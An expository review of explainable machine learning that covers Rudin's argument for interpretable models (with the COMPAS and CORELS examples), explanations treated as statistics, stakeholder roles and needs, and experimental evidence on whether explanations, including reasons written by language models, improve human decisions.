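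Letting the audience decide whether an explanation succeeds is risky. Corrêa de Araújo and colleagues repeat a warning that relying on human evaluations can lead researchers to build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. The audience usually can't check whether an explanation is faithful to the model, so faithfulness has to be a separate requirement.

### Rudin's case for models people can read

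Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes faithfulness the centre of her argument. She agrees that no single definition suits every field. In practice, though, a model is interpretable because its designers restricted its form, for instance by limiting it to a few rules. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. An explanation of an opaque model is a second, simpler model that imitates it.
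2. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, because the readable copy could replace it.
3. So an explanation of a model that really is opaque must be wrong about it somewhere.
4. The person reading the explanation cannot tell where. If the copy agrees with the original 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and any given reader may have that one.
5. A readable model is its own explanation, so this gap does not arise.
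6. In most high-stakes problems, a readable model can be about as accurate as an opaque one.
7. High-stakes decisions should therefore use readable models.

Even a copy that agrees almost perfectly with the original may do so for different reasons. Most models that predict whether someone will be arrested again use age and criminal history, but not race. Both are correlated with race, so a copy could use race to predict the original's outputs quite well. The copy would then show a defendant as high-risk because they are black, although race is not an input to the original. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it analysed COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too. A score that doesn't use race as an input can still have unequal effects, and Krishnan's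 argument supports testing for those directly.

Steps 1 to 3 are convincing for an explanation that imitates the whole model. They are less convincing for local explanations, which can be true of one case without replacing the model. "No clean record, therefore refuse" is true of the toy lender, and so is the statement that a clean record would have got this applicant approved, though both are incomplete. Rudin replies that counterfactuals are still inadequate, because the smallest change to the data may not be the smallest change for a particular person, and the model has no information about circumstances outside its database.

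She also infers from step 4 that people cannot trust the opaque model if they cannot trust its explanations. This inference seems too strong, since a long record of good results might justify relying on a model whose explanations are poor.

Her practical objections don't depend on this inference. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to combine it with the score themselves, and many may not know they have to. The score also requires more than 130 entries. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of completed forms will contain at least one error, and two identical defendants may get different decisions.

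### Does readability cost accuracy?

Everything now depends on step 6. Rudin's main example is a list of rules that a learning program called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On the Broward County data, this list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions.

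The program searches for the list that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies case } i] + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f)$$

The first part is the share of the $n$ training cases that the list $f$ gets wrong, and the second is a penalty for each rule. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an additional rule is worth including only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, but CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them and solved this problem in under a minute.

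This striking example proves less than it may seem to. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin notes that experts designed it without a standard learning algorithm, and that its documentation suggests people could read it if the company published it. Three rules matched this secret questionnaire, but that doesn't show they could match a large neural network. Similar overall error rates also don't mean that the two methods make the same prediction about each defendant.

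A more general reason to expect readable equivalents is that many models often fit the same data about equally well. The more such models there are, the better the chance that one of them is simple, though nothing guarantees it. Statisticians call the collection of nearly best models a *Rashomon set*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Models that use different combinations of inputs can do equally well because inputs overlap. Someone's age, number of convictions and age at first arrest, for example, carry much of the same information. Much of what determines the outcome is also missing from the data, which limits every model. And because the data are finite, small differences between models may be noise. A measured accuracy of 70% on 1,000 cases has a margin of error of nearly three percentage points either way.

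Rudin disputes the assumption, held by many researchers, that more interpretable models are less accurate. She criticises a widely reproduced chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling as interpretability rises, because it has no units and no data behind it. In her own work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. The team made larger gains when it could understand the results, correct the data and try again. The most accurate models it found used only a few meaningful inputs.

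Rudin's claim is compatible with Lipton's observation that linear models often need elaborately constructed inputs to match neural networks, because she limits it mainly to structured data with meaningful inputs. Where such inputs already exist, as in much of lending and criminal justice, the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often small or absent. Elsewhere, experts may need months to construct them, or the resulting inputs may be ones nobody can understand.

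Rudin suggests two rules for governments. One would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. The weaker one would only require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones are. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a stricter version of the ban, in which the deployer has to prove that no readable model of similar accuracy exists. That would probably exclude opaque models from high-stakes decisions almost entirely, since it is very hard to prove that nobody could build a better rule list. The reporting requirement seems easier to enforce, and it would show what, if anything, an organisation gains from using an opaque model.

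### Where the argument is weakest

Images and text are much harder cases for Rudin's position. A single pixel has no useful meaning, so a short rule about pixels would explain nothing. Rudin accepts that deep learning has greatly improved computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there. Rudin still maintains that designers can build in some forms of interpretability, such as reasoning from similar past cases, without losing accuracy. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen call simple, understandable models laudable where possible but difficult to achieve with text or images.

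For language models the choice may not exist. Leonelli (2026) writes in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree," and proposes instead to use a readable model for the reasoning. In a benefits office, experts would draw up a Bayesian network, a diagram of factors such as income and residency with explicit probabilities linking them. A language model would read the claimant's documents and suggest a value for each factor. The network would check that the values fit together, send doubtful ones back, and compute the result. A claimant could then object to a particular factor or link. This is a proposed design, and Leonelli describes the step from text to values as its least certain part. If the language model misreads a payslip and the mistake looks consistent with the other values, the network will use the wrong income, even though its reasoning is transparent.

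### Explanations as statistics

Some researchers would keep the methods but change what people expect from them. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that a post-hoc explanation is a statistic, much like an average, which reduces a large set of data to one number. An explanation method reduces a model $f$, a distribution of cases $\mathcal{D}$ and one case $x$ to a few numbers $F(f, \mathcal{D}, x)$. SHAP and LIME fit this description, but so do error rates and measures of fairness.

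A statistic is useful only if people know which question it answers. Counterfactuals and anchors meet this requirement, because it is clear which question each answers and which cases the answer covers, but most feature attribution methods do not. These attribution methods are all supposed to show which inputs are "important", yet their results differ widely, so Bordt and colleagues conclude that they cannot all be measuring the same thing.

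That leaves open whether one of them is right. Bordt and colleagues accept in principle that one could show this by listing the properties any good measure should have and proving that only one measure has them. Shapley values seem a good candidate because Lundberg and Lee showed that no other attribution has their three properties, but the theorem singles out a formula only once someone has chosen a baseline. The toy lender's Shapley values changed when only the baseline did, and the everyday question "how important was my record?" doesn't specify a baseline.

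Statisticians have also long seen people misread simple numbers. Scientists regularly mistake a p-value for the probability that a hypothesis is true. People can make similar errors with explanations, such as assuming that an input with an attribution of zero is irrelevant, or that a model is fair because race has an attribution of zero. Bordt and colleagues recommend using a fairness measure to find out whether a model is fair. They also doubt that any single statistic could capture something as broad as trust. Their view largely supports Krishnan's, though they still think explanations can help find out why a model is unfair.

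Proponents of treating explanations as statistics expect most explanations to be useful mainly to people trained in data science, with counterfactuals as the chief exception. They describe the main alternative as making explanations resemble the reasons people give one another, so that ordinary users can understand a system as they would a colleague. They consider that resemblance superficial. Their approach makes it clearer what an auditor can learn from an explanation, but it offers a refused applicant little beyond a counterfactual.

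### Replacing explainable AI

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, want to abandon post-hoc explanation meant to give users justified trust in complex models. DARPA set that goal for its research programme in 2016. They do not object to readable models.

Afroogh and colleagues present the problem as a dilemma. Suppose a simple model $M_2$ explains an opaque model $M_1$. If $M_2$ is complete and faithful, then $M_1$ was never really opaque, and the explanation is superfluous. If $M_2$ is incomplete or unfaithful, someone needs a third model $M_3$ to explain how $M_2$ relates to $M_1$, then perhaps a fourth, and so on without end. The first half is Rudin's argument again, and finding a readable equivalent of $M_1$ would surely count as a success. The second half assumes that an incomplete explanation is useless until something else explains it, which isn't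 generally true. A rule known to hold in 95% of the cases it covers is incomplete, but a loan officer can still use it sensibly. Afroogh and colleagues also compare the dilemma to Russell's paradox in set theory, but the dilemma contains no contradiction.

An explanation detailed enough to be faithful to a large neural network would overwhelm most users, and one they can follow has to leave out most of what the network does. Better software may ease this conflict but can't remove it as long as the network is much more complicated than anything a person can hold in mind at once.

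Afroogh and colleagues propose replacing explanations for users with expert testing and certification of a system's outputs. They model this on medicine. People have safely used the painkiller acetaminophen for decades because clinical testing showed that it worked, although scientists still do not fully understand how. Users would rely on the experts, much as patients rely on a pharmacist. Developers would still use SHAP and LIME to find faults, but would not present the results as explanations of the world. The team rejects the compromise of having experts check the explanations, arguing that an expert's approval doesn't make an unfaithful explanation faithful.

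Certification requires reliable knowledge of the right answer, which can be hard to get. A bank learns whether the people it approved repay their loans, but not whether those it refused would have. Hospital records can also mislead, as the asthma pattern did, although a doctor reviewing individual predictions might have noticed it. A drug trial measures how well a treatment works across many patients. Similarly, a certificate covers a whole system, so a loan applicant who wants to know about one decision cannot learn from it whether the bank had their income wrong.

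## Who needs an explanation, and what for?

A certificate may satisfy a regulator but give a rejected applicant nothing to act on, because the two want to know different things. Tomsett and colleagues distinguish six roles that help to sort out these differences.

### Six roles

*Creators* own or build the system. *Operators* give it inputs and receive its outputs, and *executors* make decisions using those outputs. *Decision subjects* are the people the decisions are about. *Data subjects* are people whose personal data was used to train the system, and *examiners* audit or investigate it. One person can have several roles. For example, someone planning a journey with a navigation app is an operator, an executor and a decision subject.

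The table shows who has each role when a lender assesses an applicant and when a system advises on diagnosis or treatment. In the last column, "explanations" are accounts of particular outputs, and "transparency" is information about the system's workings and training data.

| Role | Loan application | Medical advice | Main goal | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | The lender or an outside developer | The software company and the doctors and researchers who help it | Improve the system | Both |
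| Operator | Staff who deal with customers | Medical professionals | Enter the right data and pass on useful information | Explanations, plus transparency if good questions depend on it |
| Executor | Senior staff | The doctor, the patient or both | Decide well | Explanations |
| Decision subject | The applicant | The patient | Find out why, and perhaps challenge or change the decision | Explanations, sometimes transparency |
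| Data subject | Earlier applicants and others whose data the lender holds | Other patients and people in research studies | Protect their privacy and know how their data affects others | Transparency |
| Examiner | A financial regulator or ombudsman | A professional body, such as the UK's General Medical Council | Check the system or investigate past decisions | Both |

Tomsett and colleagues do not treat the loan officer as the executor. They reason that senior staff set the rules for turning a score into a decision, so the officer only communicates the result. But an officer who may overrule the recommendation makes decisions too, and needs an explanation good enough to show when overruling it would be sensible.

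The team disagreed about the medical case. The doctor chooses treatment options with the system's help, and an examiner would hold the doctor responsible for the treatment. But the patient, or a parent or guardian if the patient can't decide, ultimately decides whether to have it. A patient who is only a decision subject wants to know why the doctor chose a treatment, whereas a terminally ill patient choosing between a longer life and a more comfortable one needs information to weigh against their own preferences. It seems simplest to treat doctor and patient as executors of different decisions.

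Explanations of outputs don't help data subjects, who don't see the outputs unless they also have another role. They may instead want to know what deleting their data would achieve. Deletion doesn't change a neural network until someone retrains it, because the weights stay the same, but it immediately affects a model that assesses each new case by comparing it with stored ones.

### Where their interests conflict

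An applicant who asks how to qualify for a loan wants information that the lender may be afraid to give, because some borrowers could use it to game the score. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* that explaining a candidate's low score on a recruitment test could similarly make the test useless if candidates learned how to game it.

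The risk that borrowers will use an explanation to manipulate their scores depends on the input. A borrower who pays off arrears gets a better score and probably becomes a safer customer, so the lender has little reason to hide that arrears affect the score. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio just by getting a higher credit limit. The lender could keep its use of that ratio secret, but it might do better to stop using an input that is so easy to manipulate.

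Trade secrets and privacy are easier to protect, because a system's owner can give each role a different level of access. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that an owner could restrict details of how the model works to its creators, and withhold past cases from people who shouldn't see the personal data in them. For example, a lender that explained a refusal by showing similar applicants might reveal a neighbour's debts. It could instead give the applicant a counterfactual and let an examiner see the full records in confidence. Restricting access doesn't resolve the dispute over gaming, because the applicant needs the information the lender wants to withhold.

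People may need different documents even when they have no reason to hide anything from each other. According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), regulators and auditors may want formal, rigorous documentation, which can conflict with the simplicity that users want.

Wanting an explanation doesn't by itself show that someone should get one. In one scenario that Tomsett and colleagues consider, a military system identifies targets, and its decision subjects would like to know how to avoid detection. Langer and colleagues therefore treat the legitimacy of an aim as a separate moral and legal question.

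### Separating knowledge from needs

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object that roles are too coarse. The word "executor" covers both doctor and patient, whose medical knowledge is very different. Roles also make each need seem to belong to one group. Researchers usually treat finding faults in a model as a job for developers, yet people harmed by its errors may notice them first. Needs can also change while the role stays the same, for instance as a nurse gets used to a system.

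Sorting people on a scale from novice to expert is not much better. A patient may know nothing about machine learning but a great deal about living with an illness. Suresh and colleagues therefore distinguish three types of knowledge:

- **Formal** knowledge is theory, usually learned through long study.
- **Instrumental** knowledge is skill in applying theory and using tools.
- **Personal** knowledge comes from experience and includes a person's values.

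Each type can concern machine learning, the field the data comes from, or the *milieu*, the physical and social setting in which people use the system. For example, a doctor has formal knowledge of medicine, and a campaigner may have formal knowledge of how housing discrimination works.

Needs are described separately, at three levels. The long-term goals are to understand the model and to build trust in it. The next level has seven objectives: improving the model, checking that it complies with rules, using its output in a decision, justifying an action to someone else, finding out how one's data is used, learning about the subject, and contesting a decision. The lowest level has five tasks, and the same task can serve several objectives. For example, a doctor deciding whether to follow a prediction and a lawyer challenging it later both need to judge how reliable it was.

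The two schemes lead to different explanations for a mortgage applicant from a redlined neighbourhood, where lenders have historically refused credit, often because of the residents' race. Tomsett and colleagues treat this applicant, like any other, as a decision subject who mainly needs an explanation of the output. The lender could provide one by saying that the loan would have been approved if the applicant's income were $3,000 higher.

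Suresh and colleagues would first ask what the applicant wants to do. A statement about income may help with *recourse*, changing one's circumstances to get a different decision. It is much less useful for *contestation*, challenging the decision as mistaken, because it puts the burden of change on the applicant. To contest the refusal, the applicant would need evidence of discriminatory or arbitrary behaviour, such as worse results for comparable people from the same area, presented in a form that assumes no knowledge of machine learning. A lawyer working on the case would need the same evidence, although Tomsett and colleagues would class the lawyer as an examiner.

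The role model allows for applicants who want to challenge a decision, but the role alone doesn't show which applicants want to. The newer scheme is more precise but harder to use, because its three types of knowledge, three contexts and seven objectives give 63 combinations, and it doesn't prescribe an explanation for any of them. An organisation could sensibly use the roles to check that it hasn't forgotten anyone, and the objectives to decide what to tell each person.

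Suresh and colleagues also applied their scheme to 58 papers on interpretability. Justifying actions and improving models each appeared in 21 of them, but contesting decisions appeared in only seven and understanding how one's data is used in six. A few papers discussed persuading the user, which the scheme leaves out because it is a goal of the company deploying the system rather than a need of the user.

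### What people ask for

Langer and colleagues surveyed more than 100 publications and collected 29 aims for explanations, which they assigned to users, developers, deployers, regulators and the people affected. Trust was by far the most common aim, and others included informed consent and scientific insight. Most of the publications only claimed that explanations would serve these aims. The survey lists 35 sources for legal compliance, for instance, and none of them tested the claim. Where a source did not specify who had an aim, the team mostly relied on common sense to assign it. The survey is therefore better evidence of what researchers think people want than of what people actually want.

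In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) studied what people want to know about an AI system by having 24 participants question a researcher and then vote on whether to adopt it. Half considered a system for predicting job-seekers' chances of finding work, built by a company for Austria's public employment agency but never launched. The others considered a wristband that detects falls and monitors older people. The participants included job-seekers, job counsellors, retired people and care workers. Each had two 15-minute periods to ask questions, and for the second they received a list of questions originally collected from AI practitioners.

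They asked 388 questions, of which 187 were about the system's specifications, though many of those came up only after people had seen the list. Another 158 were about how people would use the system and the circumstances of its introduction, such as why anyone wanted it, who was responsible for it and how someone could correct a mistake. None of these types was on the practitioners' list. An employment agency couldn't answer these questions with Shapley values, but it could probably answer most of them in a page or two of plain text.

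The questions also depended on the system. Of the 31 questions about everyday operation, 30 concerned the wristband, including whether the wearer could shower with it. Of the 31 about which inputs the system used, 28 concerned the employment system. After hearing the answers, six people rated their understanding lower, perhaps because they had discovered how much they didn't know, and four rated it higher. Nine became more confident in their vote, so greater confidence is a poor sign that someone has understood an explanation.

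Specialists can find explanations difficult too. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked nine experts on EU data-protection law to imagine advising a bank that used a random forest to refuse loans automatically and wanted to explain the refusals to ordinary customers. Every expert saw Shapley values summarising the whole model, plus two of three local explanations: Shapley values for the applicant, counterfactuals, and a rule for the refusal paired with a rule for approval.

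The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. They complained that the global Shapley values included nothing about the individual customer. A small majority thought the counterfactuals suitable for contesting a decision, but the experts considered them inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. One expert thought the counterfactuals would please customers, who could improve their creditworthiness and reapply, but would not help anyone assess discrimination. In follow-up interviews with six experts, two argued strongly that an explanation should justify the decision as well as describe how the system reached it.

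Some interviewees saw no conflict between the bank's interests and the customer's when it came to explanations, while one saw "conflicts in many dimensions". Another suggested explaining in layers, with more detail for those who ask, which might also help reconcile simplicity with formal documentation. *The explanation dialogues* is a small study, and its experts were guessing what bank customers would understand. It still shows that even people who know the law well may struggle with standard explanations.

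Clinicians differ on whether they want explanations. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* reports interviews about software that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Most clinicians did not particularly want to know how an algorithm reached its answer, as long as it was highly accurate. One wanted to know less, because staff were already overwhelmed. But nine of the 20 clinicians interviewed for *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* said that an explanation would make them more confident in a recommendation, especially an unfamiliar one. They also thought it could help them discuss the decision with the patient.

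The difference may come from the task. The second study was about patients with several long-term conditions, whose doctors may have to weigh one drug's side effects against another's. A nurse quoted in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* similarly thought that allocating a bed might need less explanation than diagnosing pneumonia that resembles another lung disease. Another nurse thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did.

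Professionals also have preferences about the form of an explanation. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, the specialists who run heart-lung machines during surgery preferred a decision tree to a probability chart or a counterfactual example. One said the tree helped them construct their own decision. A counterfactual is useful to an applicant who has been refused, but less useful to someone who has to work out the right course of action independently.

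People may overstate their wish for explanations. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, describe a "why-not mentality" in which people who are asked whether they want an explanation tend to say yes because the drawbacks don't occur to them. The indifference of the clinicians who read electrocardiograms is therefore more striking than enthusiasm would have been. Whether explanations improve anyone's decisions is a separate question, which only experiments can answer.

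Policy documents give designers little help in choosing between these forms. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) notes that many call for explainability without specifying whether explanations should be local or global, or given before or after a decision. A single medical result may also need several explanations. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* suggests showing an endoscopist where the lesion is, giving a pathologist evidence they can trace to the tissue, and telling the patient in plain language what the result means and how certain it is.

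The table below matches explanations to people's goals, so the refused applicant appears twice. The pairings are partly a matter of judgement, because few studies have compared explanations across audiences.

| Audience | Question | Suitable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Where does the model go wrong, and why? | Explanations of many cases, error rates and access to the model's workings |
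| Loan officer or doctor | Should I follow this recommendation? | The main evidence in this case, how uncertain the output is, and the system's known weaknesses |
| Patient choosing a treatment | What does this mean for me, and what are my options? | A plain account of the result and its certainty, with the system's estimate kept separate from the doctor's advice |
| Refused applicant who wants to reapply | What would get me approved? | A counterfactual limited to changes the applicant can make |
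| Refused applicant who wants to contest | Was the decision mistaken or unfair? | The data used, the justification for the decision, and a comparison with similar applicants |
| Person whose data trained the model | How are you using my data, and what would deleting it do? | An account of the data's use and of whether deletion would change the model |
| Person considering whether to accept a new system | Why do you want it, and who is responsible? | A statement of its purpose, who is in charge and how to get mistakes corrected |
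| Auditor | Does the system comply with the rules, and what happened in past cases? | Formal documentation, stored decisions with their explanations, and access for testing |

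## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

A loan officer reads an explanation mainly to decide whether to follow the recommendation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines "appropriate reliance" as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Overreliance is following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance is ignoring it when it is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that overreliance is a behaviour, not a feeling. A survey of officers' trust in the system therefore doesn't measure overreliance.

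Suppose the system is right about 80 of every 100 applications, and the officer alone is right about 70. The officer could get 80 right by always agreeing with the system. To do better, the officer has to reject more bad recommendations than good ones. For example, rejecting 10 of the 20 bad recommendations and 5 of the 80 good ones gives 85 correct decisions. Researchers call doing better together than either would alone *complementary performance* or *synergy*, and it is a much harder standard to meet than beating the officer's own 70.

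Now suppose the bank adds explanations that make every recommendation a little more convincing. The officer accepts four more of the good recommendations and four more of the bad ones. The officer now relies on the recommendations more but still makes 85 correct decisions. Several of the experiments below found a similar result.

### Readable models and missed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model that used either two inputs or eight. Some saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in their answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

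In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-input model and its weights were the best at predicting its output. Predicting a model's output is the forward simulation that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed as a test of interpretability. But they didn't make better use of the model. On ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an opaque eight-input model followed theirs. Both groups would have done better on average by copying their model exactly.

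The last two apartments were unusual, and one had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and didn't use the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was much too high. Participants who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't, even though the large weight on bathrooms was on their screen. The same thing happened with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

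The likely cause is information overload. When participants in the third experiment made their own estimates before seeing the model, those who then saw the weights were better at correcting its mistakes than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual nearly eliminated the difference between the groups. People had apparently overlooked the odd combination of rooms while taking in the weights. The evidence on mistakes comes from only two apartments, one of them invented, and from lay people. Still, it suggests that a bank might gain more by flagging unusual applications than by showing its formula.

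### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Many early studies reported that explanations improved decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in these studies was usually far more accurate than the people it advised. In one study, participants trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that persuaded participants to agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores.

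Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the recommendation was to be correct. The rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was a highlighted passage chosen by LIME or an expert, and for the LSAT it was a short argument written by an expert.

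On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. With the AI's recommendation and confidence score, they were right 89% of the time, which was better than either they or the AI did alone. With an explanation of the recommended answer as well, they were right 88% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On the other two tasks, people with the AI's help also did better than either alone, and explanations again made no clear difference.

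The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the recommended answer tended to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious errors made participants more sceptical.

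They also tried explanations that adapted to the AI's confidence, giving the case for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. Participants became less willing to follow doubtful recommendations, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Participants who distrusted the AI still had to find the right answer themselves.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many experiments contributed more than one effect size because they had several conditions or measures. Each effect size is a Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the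 numbers.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | *AutoAnalysis*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955, of which 171 also allow a comparison with the AI alone |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |
| Role of explanations | No significant effect | Larger gains over people alone |

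In both analyses, AI helped people on average, but people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. In the 2024 data, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 where people were more accurate than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was more accurate. One set of experiments used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. If so, it will get harder for people and AI together to outperform either alone as AI systems overtake people at more tasks.

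Because of the 2024 result on explanations, the team suggested that researchers give the topic less attention. In *AutoAnalysis*, however, studies that provided explanations had significantly larger gains over people alone ($p = 0.002$). This evidence is weaker than it looks because the team tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. The gains are also measured against people alone, so if the AI performs better than people, explanations that merely make people agree with it more will produce the same result.

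### Reasons written by language models

A language model can write several paragraphs of reasons for any recommendation. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that users take polished text as a sign of reliability. Whether the reasons reflect how the model reached its recommendation is a separate problem, and they could in principle help people make better decisions even if they don't.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help people make better decisions. Its 320 participants each judged 20 cases. Half the participants predicted whether people in census data earned above a certain income, and the other half predicted whether school students would pass a course. All of them saw a prediction by the language model GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 70% of cases. One group got only the prediction.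 The other three groups also got an explanation, which was neutral for one group, mildly persuasive for another and extremely persuasive for the third.

Accuracy was about the same in all four groups, although Marusich and colleagues had expected persuasive explanations to reduce it. But people who read neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction. The increase for mildly persuasive explanations was just short of statistically significant, and extreme persuasion seemed to put some readers off. Explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating, but it would explain why relying more on a fairly accurate AI did not improve accuracy.

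In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found much the same among people with relevant training. Forty-seven tutors and 48 people recruited online judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, with advice from GPT-4 that was right 80% of the time. Adding GPT-4's written reasons to its verdict increased overreliance and reduced underreliance, but did not significantly change accuracy. Tutors also took longer with the reasons, spending about 10 seconds on each case compared with 6 without them.

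When GPT-4 was wrong, tutors gave the same wrong answer 66% of the time if they saw only its verdict, and 75% if they also saw its reasons. Those figures overstate GPT-4's influence, because tutors working without AI were wrong on 52% of such cases. Despite their experience, the tutors also often overrode GPT-4 when it was right, and across all conditions they were slightly less accurate than the people recruited online.

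Unlike those two experiments, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tracked each person's answer as the information arrived. Twenty-seven students worked on visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern is missing. Each student answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, which was either a written rationale or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. Students could change their answer at each stage and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

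| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made the students more accurate without making them more confident, while the explanation increased only their confidence. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. However, a second experiment, which divided 100 students among five conditions, reached a similar result. Students who worked alone got 25% of the puzzles right, and those with the AI's answer got between 54% and 61%. Also showing them a rationale, a heatmap or the AI's probabilities for each option made no significant difference.

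### Where explanations did help

The third experiment by Cohen and colleagues is the clearest success. They gave 80 students ten LSAT questions each, with advice from ChatGPT-5, and picked the questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

| What students saw | Correct answers | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
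| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and the AI's own explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students who read the AI's own explanation did better than the AI's 60%. They followed more good advice and recovered from more bad advice, whereas in most of the other experiments people improved at one only by getting worse at the other. The students still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

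Each group had only 20 students, and no students worked without AI, so the experiment can't establish that the combination did better than the students would have done alone. We also can't tell from it why the results differed between the LSAT and the visual puzzles, because the models and the quality of the explanations differed too. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a written question, but a reader has to translate a verbal account of a visual pattern back into shapes. A student can also check each step of an LSAT argument against the question.

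Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by people's behavior. Researchers tested explanations and other interventions, such as changes to how people interact with the system. Seven studies reported improvements, five reported harm and six found no clear effect. A designer can't assume from these results that an explanation will improve decisions, and would have to test it on the actual task.

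### What an explanation could add for an ideal reasoner

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, ask how much an explanation could possibly help before anyone runs an experiment. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often every combination of information and outcome occurs, and always takes the action with the best expected result. If this person sees information $V$, their expected score is

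$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s) \mid V = v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

Here $s$ is the unknown fact, such as whether an applicant will repay, $a$ is an action, and $u(a,s)$ is the score for taking action $a$ when the fact is $s$. The inner average is the expected score of an action, given what the decision-maker has seen. The decision-maker chooses the action with the highest expected score, and the outer average covers everything they might see. Guo and colleagues call $R_V$ the *rational-agent benchmark*. Nobody with the same information can do better on average. Someone with no information about the case would have to take the same action every time, so their best expected score is $R_\varnothing = \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)]$.

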